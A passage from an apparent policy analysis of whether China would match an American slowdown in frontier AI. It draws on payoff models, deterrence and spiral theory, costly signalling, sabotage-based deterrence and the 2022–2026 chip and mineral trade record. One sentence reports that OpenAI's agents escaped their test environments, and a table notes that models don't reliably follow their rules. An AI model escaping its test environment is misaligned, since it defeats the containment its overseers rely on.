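| Pauses | Pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0% |
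| Pauses | Races | 0.50, 0.31 | 0.43, 0.24 | 6.6% |
| Races | Pauses | 0.60, 0.02 | 0.47, −0.11 | 12.8% |
| Races | Races | 0.47, 0.08 | 0.32, −0.07 | 15% |

If C is 1, the laggard races when the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 27% to 44% and its payoff from 0.27 to 0.31. If C is 2, the extra chance of winning isn't worth the danger, so the laggard pauses too. But if the leader raced, the laggard would also race, for a payoff of −0.07 instead of −0.11. American restraint therefore changes China's best move for any C between 1.57 and 3.63.

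The leader would pause in both cases, even at C = 1, where it knows the laggard will race. Pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 6.6%, because the leader still has a 56% chance of winning safely. So in this example the fourth premise can be true while the conclusion drawn from it, that the United States should not slow down, is false.

The leader could do better at C = 1 if it could credibly threaten to resume racing. The laggard would then choose between 0.27 from a mutual pause and 0.08 from a mutual race, and would pause. But the laggard has no reason to believe the threat, because carrying it out would lower the leader's payoff from 0.50 to 0.47. That difference is small enough that a government that feared defeat slightly more, or catastrophe slightly less, would carry out the threat.

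### A longer lead makes matching harder

The thresholds change with the size of the lead. The table shows how high C must be for each country to pause, with W fixed at 1 and σ at 0.2.

| Gap | Leader, if laggard pauses | Leader, if laggard races | Laggard, if leader pauses | Laggard, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 2.16 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.2 | any C | 0.70 | 1.57 | 3.63 |
| 0.4 | any C | any C | 2.10 | 4.58 |

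A longer lead makes it easier for the leader to pause but harder to get the laggard to follow. A laggard far behind has little chance of winning if both pause, so it gives up little by gambling. This conflicts with Anthropic's view that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. The model leaves out some of Anthropic's reasons, such as the pressure a large lead might put on Beijing to negotiate. Still, tighter chip controls could make a pause safer for the United States but less attractive for China to match.

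The trust dilemma appears only when the countries are nearly level, which for these values of W and σ means a gap below about 0.12. With a larger gap, the leader should pause alone or not at all, regardless of whether it trusts the laggard. The symmetrical games in the earlier models may therefore describe the United States and China poorly.

A smaller prize, by contrast, makes the laggard much more willing to match a pause. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 at a gap of 0.2, the laggard matches when C is above 0.80, about half the earlier threshold. Less certainty about who will win also lowers the threshold. When the outcome is more certain, at σ = 0.1, the laggard matches only if C is above 3.56, because racing then improves its chances more.

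### How far to trust the numbers

In this model, a country that pauses keeps developing and can still build superintelligence first, even against a racing rival. Roussel and colleagues describe a temporary halt, but their formulas fit paced training better. In a long and complete stop, the leader would lose much more than 0.15 of capability. If it lost 0.4 and racing still carried a 15% risk, the laggard would match the pause only if C were above 3.2.

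The 15% risk is also an assumption, based on surveys. In one, between 38% and 51% of about 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of this kind of disaster. But the median forecasts of human extinction cited in the paper are around 5%. If racing carried a 5% risk and gave the same boost in speed, the laggard's threshold would rise from 1.57 to 6.7. A government that thinks its engineers can handle the danger would therefore race against a paused rival, unless it thought losing control was many times worse than losing the race.

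In the model, each country also chooses only once. A real leader could pause, watch what China did and start again, which would limit its losses if China raced. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a game played over time, pausing would make sense until the chance of getting ahead was worth more than a bit more safety. A country could then match a pause in good faith for a year and break it near the end. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race is over once one side wins. If the loser could still build an uncontrolled system later, winning carefully would protect the leader less, and the leader's pause would reduce the danger by less than the table shows.

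Neither country acts as a single player. Even if pausing were Beijing's best move, Beijing would have to impose it on Chinese companies, which have no reason to weigh a worldwide catastrophe as a government might. The United States has similar problems because its companies compete and it holds a presidential election every four years. A leader who will be out of office before the danger arrives might care more about this year's economy.

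The largest uncertainty is C itself, because each government acts on its own estimate. If Washington put C at 2 and Beijing put it at 1, the United States would pause and China would exploit the pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, but most of their evidence comes from the United States and its allies. They cite American polls, open letters, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025, and the safety institutes that followed the Bletchley summit. China's view matters more here because the laggard's estimate determines whether it matches a pause. Chinese leaders speak of losing control of AI, but their speeches don't show how they would weigh that danger against the prize.

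China would also have a reason to overstate its fear. At C = 1, the laggard gets 0.31 if the leader pauses and 0.08 if the leader races, so it wants the leader to pause even though it plans to race itself.

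## Restraint as reassurance or as weakness

China's answer to an American slowdown would depend partly on whether Beijing took it as evidence that Washington doesn't want to dominate China or as a sign that the Americans had lost their nerve. The fourth premise of the objection, that restraint would not change China's course, leaves no hope of the first reading. Whether that is right depends on what kind of rival China is.

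### Two models of a rival

The American political scientist Robert Jervis described two kinds of rival in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the spiral model, the rival arms because it is afraid. Punishing it confirms its fear, so it arms more, and the state that punished it decides that the punishment was too mild. Two states with small differences can come close to war this way. Under this model, the better policy is to conciliate the rival.

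In the deterrence model, the rival wants more than it admits. It sees a concession as proof that its pressure worked, so it makes further demands. When the other side finally stands firm, the rival no longer believes the warnings and goes too far. Under this model, a state should stand firm from the start.

Pressure and restraint each fail when a government uses them on the wrong rival. If Washington treated a frightened China as an aggressor, it would answer every Chinese advance with tighter controls and faster training, which would give Beijing more reason to hurry. If it treated an aggressive China as frightened, it would slow down, lose much of its lead, and then find that Beijing ignored its threats to speed up again. An ignored threat is less dangerous in AI than in a military standoff, because the United States could carry it out by restarting its own training runs.

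Governments are also bad at judging which case they are in. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout on Jervis's ideas, explains that leaders tend to think circumstances forced them into their own hostile acts, and to assume that the other side knows this. An American official who sees chip controls as purely protective might therefore mistake Chinese anger for malice or bluff. Chinese officials can misread American reactions to China's conduct in the same way.

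But a spiral can start without a mistake. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and Charles Glaser's 1997 article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* calls this the rational foundation of the spiral model. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, notes that a state can take such steps knowingly. Talks can clear up a misunderstanding, but they would help much less if American AI really might disarm China one day, since Beijing's fear would then be correct.

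### Which rival China resembles

The MIT handout lists four conditions that affect whether concessions or threats work better, and they point in different directions for China.

Concessions are most dangerous when the rival is knowingly an aggressor. China's AI plans and budgets look more like steady pursuit than a bid for dominance. But a government with modest aims in AI could still use an AI lead for other purposes, and Beijing has never given up its claim to Taiwan.

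The second condition is whether the rival's claims are legitimate, because giving in to an illegitimate claim encourages more of them. China hasn't demanded that American companies slow down, so a slowdown would not reward a demand or a threat. The first step in the deterrence model, in which the rival thinks it has frightened its opponent into a concession, would therefore be missing. Beijing might still conclude that American companies were afraid of their own products, or that Washington couldn't control them, but it wouldn't learn from either that threats work.

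The other two conditions favour firmness. Strong states are more likely to credit their own power for a concession, and China is strong. Concessions are also riskier when the rival can use what it gains to take more, as it can in AI, where better models help to build the next ones. A long slowdown would therefore be riskier than a short one, since China would have more time to build on what it gained.

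### Attack, defence and general-purpose models

Jervis asked in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) when states that want only security can stop competing. He argued that it depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether other states can tell the two apart.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can't tell them apart** | Doubly dangerous: arming for safety looks like preparing to attack, and striking first pays | A security dilemma, but both sides can be safe at once |
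| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, with some warning | Doubly stable |

Frontier AI belongs in the top row, because the same skills serve attack and defence, and a training run for a coding assistant looks much like one for a hacking tool. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles.

Analysts disagree about which column AI belongs in. Nobody yet knows whether it could overcome a nuclear deterrent, and some whom Rendall and colleagues cite also fear that it will help attackers invent biological weapons. Governments will act on what they believe, so even a mistaken fear of a first strike could put AI in the most dangerous box.

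Other states could judge American intentions more easily from a halt in training than from a model, because a state that hoped to dominate others through AI would have little reason to stop improving it. But if American companies stopped training and kept doubling their data centres, Beijing could reasonably suspect that they were preparing to restart at a larger scale, even though they might only be building to meet customer demand.

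Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety research as another signal of cooperative intentions. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No government wants its rival to lose control of an AI. But some safety methods also make a model more useful, so sharing them could help China catch up.

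### What each model predicts

Nobody has tested either model on an American AI slowdown, but they imply different Chinese behaviour within a year of one.

| What to watch | If the spiral model is right | If the deterrence model is right |
|---|---|---|
| American chips reportedly held in Hong Kong | Beijing keeps most of them out, to protect Huawei | Beijing lets them in quickly |
| Largest Chinese training runs | They grow more slowly than before | They jump, as companies or the state pool chips |
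| Talks on AI incidents and testing | Beijing takes them up and makes offers of its own | Beijing asks for more each time Washington gives something |
| Official language | Less about containment, more about shared risks | The slowdown shows that America is in decline |
| Answer to an American warning that it will resume | Beijing offers something to prevent it | Beijing ignores it |

China would ask Washington to relax its chip controls whether it was frightened or ambitious, so the request would reveal little about its motives. Its actions after getting some relief would be better evidence.

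If Chinese companies kept releasing better AI systems at the usual pace, neither model would explain it well. The most likely explanation would be that they had been competing for customers, and that neither American pressure nor restraint had much effect on them. The fourth premise would then be true for a reason that has little to do with China's intentions.

The evidence would also have to arrive quickly. By Gan's simple formula, if American companies stopped completely with a six-month lead and China needed nine months to catch up, the lead would shrink to about 3.4 months after three months and 1.5 months after six. Chip imports and companies' quarterly spending could show a change in that time. Annual budgets and national plans would probably come too late.

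### When a slowdown is a costly signal

A state that wants to be trusted can send a costly signal, an action that a hostile state would be unwilling to take. A sacrifice alone isn't enough, because it has to hurt a hostile state more than a trustworthy one. Andrew Kydd, who built the standard mathematical model of this kind of reassurance, found that it works when trustworthy states will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones.

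A slowdown can show that an American government wants safety rather than dominance, because a government bent on dominance values its lead more. Suppose that China's trust is worth 5 points to either kind of government. For each month of slowdown, a safety-seeking government loses a third of a point, mostly in lost business, while a dominance-seeking one loses 1.5 points, because it is giving away the lead it needs. Both would accept a one-month slowdown, so Beijing would learn nothing from it. Only the safety-seeking government would accept a slowdown longer than about 3.3 months.

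These numbers are invented, and changing one of them makes the slowdown needed to convince Beijing much longer. A government that plans to dominate China may have more to gain from calming China first. If it values trust at 10, it would keep up the pretence for 6.7 months. A slowdown long enough to convince Beijing would then use up most of the nine months that China might need to catch up.

By the same reasoning, Washington can learn about China. A Chinese government that wanted to dominate would give up a lot by matching a slowdown, especially when it had a chance to take the lead. If it matched one anyway, in a way that outsiders could check, Washington would have good reason to revise its opinion. Kydd and Glaser both think states can learn about each other's motives from such choices. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong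 support for the direction of the effects it predicts, though players in a laboratory risk far less than governments do.

The slowdowns that American companies report so far are weak signals by this standard, and Beijing knows of them only from the companies' own statements. OpenAI paused some work after its agents escaped their test environments, so the pause is better evidence about its agents than about Washington's intentions. Altman says that OpenAI lost ground to competitors, but the main beneficiaries were probably other American companies, so the American lead over China may not have shrunk at all.

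An industry-wide slowdown would be a better signal, even if the companies chose it themselves. Chinese observers don't always separate American companies from their government. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, told Global Times that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security, according to Stan.

### Ways to demonstrate restraint

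Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They fear that a rival might otherwise start a war to stop America from getting such AI. By "restraint" they mean a promise about how America would use AI, and they don't cover slowing its development. Still, they give the most detailed account of what could make an American promise believable.

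They identify two difficulties, a power shift and a type shift. A penalty that deters the United States today may seem trivial to it once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. Beijing might also trust the current American leaders but doubt their successors, or worry that power would change the current ones.

In one formal model, America sends a signal, the rival decides whether to attack, and America then gets a decisive advantage that it can use or leave alone. Costs that America bears whatever it does later don't reassure the rival, because an aggressive America would accept them too, wait until it had the advantage, and then use it. A penalty for breaking a promise not to use the advantage works only if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. The rival then learns that aggression wouldn't benefit America, but not whether America is peaceful.

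They consider the following measures, among others.

| Measure | How it would reassure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges and regular diplomacy | Breaking a pledge damages America's reputation | American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival |
| Writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow | Models would refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty | Models don't reliably follow their rules, and developers could change them |
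| Stronger powers for Congress over first strikes and covert action | A president would face more objections and delay | A brief attack by AI weapons might fall outside the legal definition of armed conflict |
| Placing chips in another country, where America could use them remotely | The host could seize or destroy them if America broke its promise | The loss might not matter enough, or America might take the chips back by force |
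| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | America couldn't use them to strike first | They would have to make up much of the arsenal, and nobody could be able to fool them |
| Automatic shutdown of important assets, such as military data centres, after a first strike | Punishment would not depend on anyone's decision | A false alarm could trigger it, and America could build new systems without it |

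Patell and Guest think that no single measure in the first three rows would be enough, and that the last three are speculative. Washington also seems very unlikely to accept the last three now. But Patell and Guest point out that a rival doesn't need complete reassurance. For example, if China would take drastic action only when it saw more than a 20% chance that America would threaten its survival, lowering its estimate from 25% to 15% would be enough. China may also need less reassurance because it doubts that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or because it expects to catch up later.

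A slowdown delays the American advantage itself, so for a while Beijing doesn't have to guess what a future president would do with it. But the reassurance lasts only as long as the slowdown, which a new president could end. Housing chips abroad could make a pause harder to reverse, since the host country could refuse remote access for any training that broke its terms. This would adapt an idea from Patell and Guest, who designed it to punish aggression.

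### The mixed signal of September

Amodei's September essay called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls, and Chinese commentators thought he wanted two incompatible things. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator whom Stan quotes, said that Amodei admits a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation while seeking to widen the American lead.

Some arithmetic supports Xiang's complaint. If tighter controls and an end to distillation produced the lead that Anthropic expects, American companies could slow by six months and still be at least as far ahead as they are now. Even an American government that wanted to dominate China could accept that plan, so Beijing could learn almost nothing about American intentions from the proposal.

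Amodei has a reasonable answer under the deterrence model. If China would exploit a slowdown, the controls limit how much it could gain, and without them Washington might never agree to slow down. His essay also had to persuade Americans who fear China, and a version that pleased Beijing would probably have failed to do that. But controls that reassure Washington can also alarm Beijing, and under the spiral model that alarm would make China less likely to slow down.

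September was a poor test of how China responds to restraint. Amodei doesn't speak for the American government, which rejected a slowdown and then tightened the controls in November. The July calls for a slowdown didn't include his demands about chips, but they were also only statements by private citizens. The best test of the two models would be a real American slowdown with no new measures against China, which nobody has tried yet.

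### Holding a rival back by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that voluntary restraint would last. They expect armed forces to want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, and each side to suspect the other of cheating. They propose instead that great powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes this sabotage as cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

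The idea comes from the deterrence tradition, but it would result in a form of mutual slowdown, since American projects would be as exposed as Chinese ones. It would also give an American government that had slowed down a way to respond to a Chinese sprint other than resuming the race.

The main objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Suppose success is worth V, sabotage works with probability s, and a sabotaged state suffers an extra loss K, such as wasted money or a wider conflict. Racing is then worth (1 − s)V − sK on average, and stopping is worth zero. If K is zero, racing is better unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works 80% of the time, K must be more than a quarter of V to deter a state from racing.

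The threat of sabotage is much stronger if stopping brings a benefit. If the rival would stop too, and a mutual halt were worth more than a fifth of V, the same 80% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter even with no extra penalty. The threat therefore works better when combined with an offer of mutual restraint.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that threats are useful even against a state that won't stop. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, above all fully automated AI research. If it refused all inspection and kept building defences, its rivals would learn that its aims were hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that they ignore the possibility of building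 trust deliberately.

Deterrence also requires both sides to understand the threat the same way. Jervis wrote in *Deterrence and Perception* that it can fail when they disagree about how much harm the punishment would do, or how likely it is. A Chinese official who thinks superintelligence is decades away might not believe that America would attack a data centre to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless activity, though they think a visible intelligence explosion could change that.

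Better defences could make the arrangement more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if data centres became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. But American companies have to improve their security to keep China from stealing their models, and Beijing might not be able to tell protection against theft from protection against sabotage.

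## How China has answered American chip and AI policy since 2022

The United States has not slowed frontier AI, so the closest evidence of how Beijing would respond comes from trade in chips and minerals. Since 2022 Washington has tightened its technology rules several times and loosened them a few times, and China has often followed with controls of its own. The fourth premise, that American choices don't change China's, looks too strong if China reciprocates in trade, but more plausible if China has simply been carrying out a plan for self-reliance.

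### American restrictions and what followed

China's main leverage is in minerals. It makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips, according to US government estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also dominates the processing of heavy rare earths, metals used in electric motors, guidance systems and advanced chips.

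| American move | China's next step | Did officials name the American move? | Signs of earlier planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment | December 2022: complaint to the World Trade Organization | Yes | None |
| Up to mid-2023: blacklisting of Chinese companies | July 2023: licences for exports of gallium and germanium | No, they denied targeting any country | Advance notice to Washington and Brussels |
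| 2 December 2024: third round of chip controls | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | No, but the ban covered only the United States | One day is too short to draft it |
| April 2025: worldwide tariffs, then a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | Not the chip ban, which came later | Unclear |
| 29 September 2025: extension of the blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries | 9 October 2025: much wider rare-earth controls | Unclear, since the controls covered all countries | Six sets of rules in ten days |
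| June 2026: suspension of two Anthropic models | None known | | |
| 16 November 2026: limits on renting chips abroad | 17 November 2026: threat of countermeasures | Yes | None |

China's first response to the US chip curbs was slow and mild. It took more than two months to file a WTO complaint, which the Commerce Ministry called a way "to defend our legitimate interests", according to RTHK's *China starts WTO action against US chip curbs* (2022). The case has achieved little, and the US Trade Representative still lists it as pending in *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*.

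In 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. RTHK (2023), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, noted that the move followed years of American blacklisting and came days before a visit by Janet Yellen, then the US Treasury secretary. A ministry spokeswoman said the licences were not aimed at any country, as Zhong (2023) reports in *China's export control measures not a complete ban*. Her denial deserves little weight because China was suing the United States over export controls at the time, and admitting to retaliation would have weakened its case. China imposed similar licences on graphite after Washington widened its chip controls in October 2023.

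China's December 2024 ban on mineral exports to the United States is the clearest case of a response to American policy. The Ministry of Commerce announced it the day after a new American rule and applied it to the United States alone. In the notice, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), the ministry cited national security and non-proliferation and did not mention the American rule. It also threatened to punish anyone in another country who passed the minerals on to Americans, much as American controls apply to American technology abroad.

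Officials probably drafted the ban before the American announcement, since the ban came only a day later. But they had no need to wait for the announcement if they wanted the ban for their own reasons, so they might not have imposed it otherwise.

China announced export licences for rare earths on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced his tariffs. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) links the licences to the tariffs. They were not an answer to that month's American ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls, because Washington did not tell Nvidia about the ban until 9 April.

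The controls of October 2025 went furthest. A company outside China would have needed Beijing's permission to export goods that contained more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth materials or were made with Chinese rare-earth technology, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). Beijing announced the controls ten days after Washington extended its blacklist to subsidiaries. Most of those ten days were a Chinese public holiday, so Beijing must have written much of the text before the American rule appeared.

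Timing alone can mislead about whether a Chinese measure is a response to an American one, because Washington acts so often. It has added over 1,300 Chinese companies to its main blacklist, the Entity List, since 2013, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026). That averages about two a week, so almost any Chinese measure would come soon after some American one. The case that the December 2024 ban was a response is stronger, because it came a day after a major American rule and applied only to Americans. The case for the October 2025 controls is weaker, though Beijing later suspended them in a deal that also delayed the blacklist rule.

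### When Washington eased

| American easing | What China did | Did easing bring easing? |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025: Washington lets Nvidia sell the H20 again | By November, Beijing bars its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips | No |
| October–November 2025: lower tariffs and a delay of the subsidiary rule | One-year suspension of the October controls and the minerals ban | Yes, in part |
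| January 2026: case-by-case licences for the H200 | Beijing keeps most of the chips out of the mainland | No |
| September 2026: two more months of the trade truce | November 2026: suspensions extended into January 2027 | Yes |

Trump and Xi agreed to the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and postponed the subsidiary rule, according to Antena 3's *China ridică temporar restricțiile*. China suspended its October controls and the December 2024 minerals ban. This is the best evidence for tit for tat, because each side suspended an export restriction in the same deal and for about the same period.

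The truce mostly reversed recent escalation, and neither side gave up its older controls. China's largest concession was to suspend rules it had announced four weeks earlier. It kept its ban on exports to the American military and its export licensing for the seven rare earths, and exporters of gallium and germanium still needed approval. Trump kept the chip controls and said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then the company's best, would not go to China.

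China also seems to have delivered less than it promised. In September 2026 American officials complained that rare-earth shipments were falling short, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that exports to the United States were still about 75% below their level before the controls, according to a November 2026 CNN report. The drop may partly reflect American buyers finding other suppliers, but a licensing system also lets Beijing hold back shipments without formally breaking the truce.

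When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20 and later the H200, Beijing discouraged or blocked most purchases. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reported the ban on Nvidia purchases in the same week that China suspended its mineral controls. Beijing may not have regarded the chip sales as a favour, since they also threatened to keep Chinese companies dependent on an American supplier that Washington could cut off again.

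### A threat without a countermeasure

Beijing responded differently to the remote-access rule of November 2026. The Foreign Ministry called it "economic coercion" that broke the two sides' understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January.

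Under strict tit for tat, Beijing would have brought the ban back, which it could have done by letting the suspension lapse on 27 November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks Chinese officials saw the rule as the work of one faction in Washington and wanted to preserve their relationship with Trump. "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls," she said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

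Beijing may only have postponed its response. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, analysts told CNA that China was prepared to respond in kind to further restrictions. The tariff truce ends on 10 January, and Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on China the day after Beijing extended its suspension.

China may also have responded in the talks on AI safety. *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, in The Straits Times, reports that officials expected to hold their first AI dialogue at the Shenzhen summit. Bessent and He Lifeng don't appear to have met on AI there. Nobody has shown that the new chip rule was the cause. If it was, the chip controls also set back the safety talks, as Sheehan feared when he argued for keeping the two separate.

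### Tit for tat or a plan

China's responses have been only partly tit for tat. Two of the seven American restrictions in the first table led to new Chinese controls within ten days, and a third, in April 2025, came alongside tariffs that also led to new controls in that time. The other four drew a lawsuit, a threat, no known response, or licences with no clear trigger. China eased its own controls when American easing was part of a negotiated deal with set dates, but not when Washington allowed more chip sales without such a deal.

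The self-reliance reading explains the chip refusals better. China named technological self-reliance a national priority in its Five-Year Plan for 2016–2020, well before the 2022 controls. Its capacity to make older kinds of chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The research company TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to have half of China's AI chip market this year.

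But the plan is also partly a response to American policy. CSIS found that Chinese manufacturers were buying domestic chips both to hedge against future controls and because of government pressure. According to The Insider, Chen Yixin wrote in his September article that Beijing had responded to the Biden and Trump administrations' restrictions by developing its own processors. Chen had a political reason to blame the United States for a policy China had already chosen, but companies that suddenly lose a supplier do have good reason to look for another.

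The two readings are therefore compatible. China chose the direction itself, and American pressure probably made it move faster, which would help explain why the policy continued after that pressure eased. Similarly, if American racing has made Chinese leaders take frontier AI models more seriously, an American slowdown might not return them to their earlier view.

Mineral controls suit tit for tat much better than chip factories. Beijing can impose or suspend a licensing requirement in a day, but a factory takes years to build and is hard to abandon. A cut in the size of training runs falls in between. The government could order one quickly, but companies couldn't recover the lost months of progress by resuming.

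### What the controls did to Chinese companies

The effect of American controls on Chinese companies matters because companies, more than officials, build China's frontier models. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of products with military uses. A draft of the rule covered 77 product categories, but the US government removed 18 before it took effect. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with those that had imported only products from the 18 removed categories.

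After 2007, the affected companies' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by almost 90%. Their spending on research and development rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many patent applications related to them. Most of the affected companies' extra innovation came from those not owned by the state, which suggests that they were replacing lost supplies for commercial reasons, without needing an order from Beijing.

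American officials chose which products to remove partly by military use and by whether other countries sold them, so the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways. The economists found similar results with other statistical methods. But the products of 2007 were much easier to replace than today's AI chips, and the number of patents is a poor measure of patent quality.

Albertson and colleagues found that companies on the Entity List lost 58% of their revenue, 33% of their jobs and 36% of their assets compared with similar companies, though most survived. Several studies they cite report that listed companies become more innovative, but one common measure of innovation, research spending as a share of revenue, can rise without extra research. A company that loses 58% of its revenue and keeps its research budget unchanged will more than double that share.

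*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to AI. It measures how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied projects related to language models in the weeks around four American policy events, including the chip controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024. The weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also published relatively more on ways to save computing power.

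These results are suggestive at best. The researchers inferred developers' countries from the time of day, counting every copy made before 18:00 as Chinese. GitHub's public records use universal time, so that window would also include Europe's working day. The fourth event was the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidised American chip factories. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, so the boom that followed may explain some of the growth in efficiency research.

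All three studies measure what happened when the United States imposed restrictions. None measures what Chinese companies do when the United States eases them, or the pace of frontier models. The studies are good evidence that Chinese companies react to American policy, but weak evidence about whether those companies would slow down.

### Why chips are a poor test of a slowdown

Most of this record shows how Beijing responds to American measures that harm China. A government that retaliates against pressure might also reciprocate restraint, as the spiral model predicts, or it might benefit from restraint without reciprocating. China's retaliation over minerals is consistent with both possibilities. It shows that Beijing pays attention to American moves, which is only part of what reciprocity requires.

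The cases of easing are also a poor guide to how China would respond to an American slowdown. More American chip sales add to what Chinese developers can do, while a slowdown would leave China's compute unchanged and give its companies time to catch up. Beijing could answer the chip sales by approving more mineral exports, but to match a slowdown it would have to hold back companies that are competing for customers at home and abroad. It has never done that in return for anything the United States has offered.

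The closest the United States has come to a slowdown was the White House's brief suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. China isn't known to have responded, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July. This is weak evidence of how China would respond to a slowdown, because the suspension didn't stop Anthropic from building new models and Beijing had no reason to see a cybersecurity measure as an offer of restraint. A Chinese developer also couldn't have changed its training plans that quickly.

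The truce offers some encouragement for a negotiated slowdown, because two governments that deeply distrust each other exchanged temporary suspensions with set dates and renewed them during a dispute over chips. But rare-earth shipments fell short, even though Washington could measure them. Compliance with a promise to train AI models more slowly would be harder to measure, and keeping that promise would be a bigger sacrifice for China than suspending a month-old export rule.

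This history is more useful for judging Amodei's September proposal, which combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls. China has responded to chip controls often enough that it would probably do so again. It would probably start by restricting mineral exports, which it can do within a day, and this could raise costs for American makers of chips and data-centre equipment. Beijing could impose these restrictions even if Chinese laboratories kept training models at the same pace.

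## How rivals answered earlier acts of restraint

The trade record mostly shows how Beijing reacts when Washington harms it. The Cold War is a closer parallel to a slowdown, because several times the United States or the Soviet Union gave something up first and waited to see what the other would do.

Sceptics often quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary: "When we built, they built. When we cut, they built even more." This version comes second-hand from an interview in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, and others quote him slightly differently. The interviewee supports Brown's claim by noting that the United States stopped at 1,000 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union went on to 1,600. But Washington stopped because it thought it had enough, not as an offer to Moscow. Its arsenal also kept growing, because from 1970 it put several warheads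 on many of its missiles.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, argues more broadly that other countries have not matched American nuclear restraint, and that the Soviet Union sometimes did the opposite of the United States in building weapons. The individual cases are more mixed.

### Osgood's small steps

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start mutual restraint between enemies, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension, then takes a series of small steps that it describes in advance and the rival can see. It invites the rival to reciprocate but carries out each step even if the rival has promised nothing. It takes bigger steps if the rival reciprocates, and if the rival takes advantage, it retaliates in proportion and then tries again. It keeps its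 nuclear deterrent throughout, so no single step can put it in serious danger.

GRIT differs from tit for tat mainly in what happens after a refusal. Under tit for tat, two suspicious governments can each wait for the other indefinitely. A government following GRIT accepts a few unanswered steps in order to overcome that suspicion.

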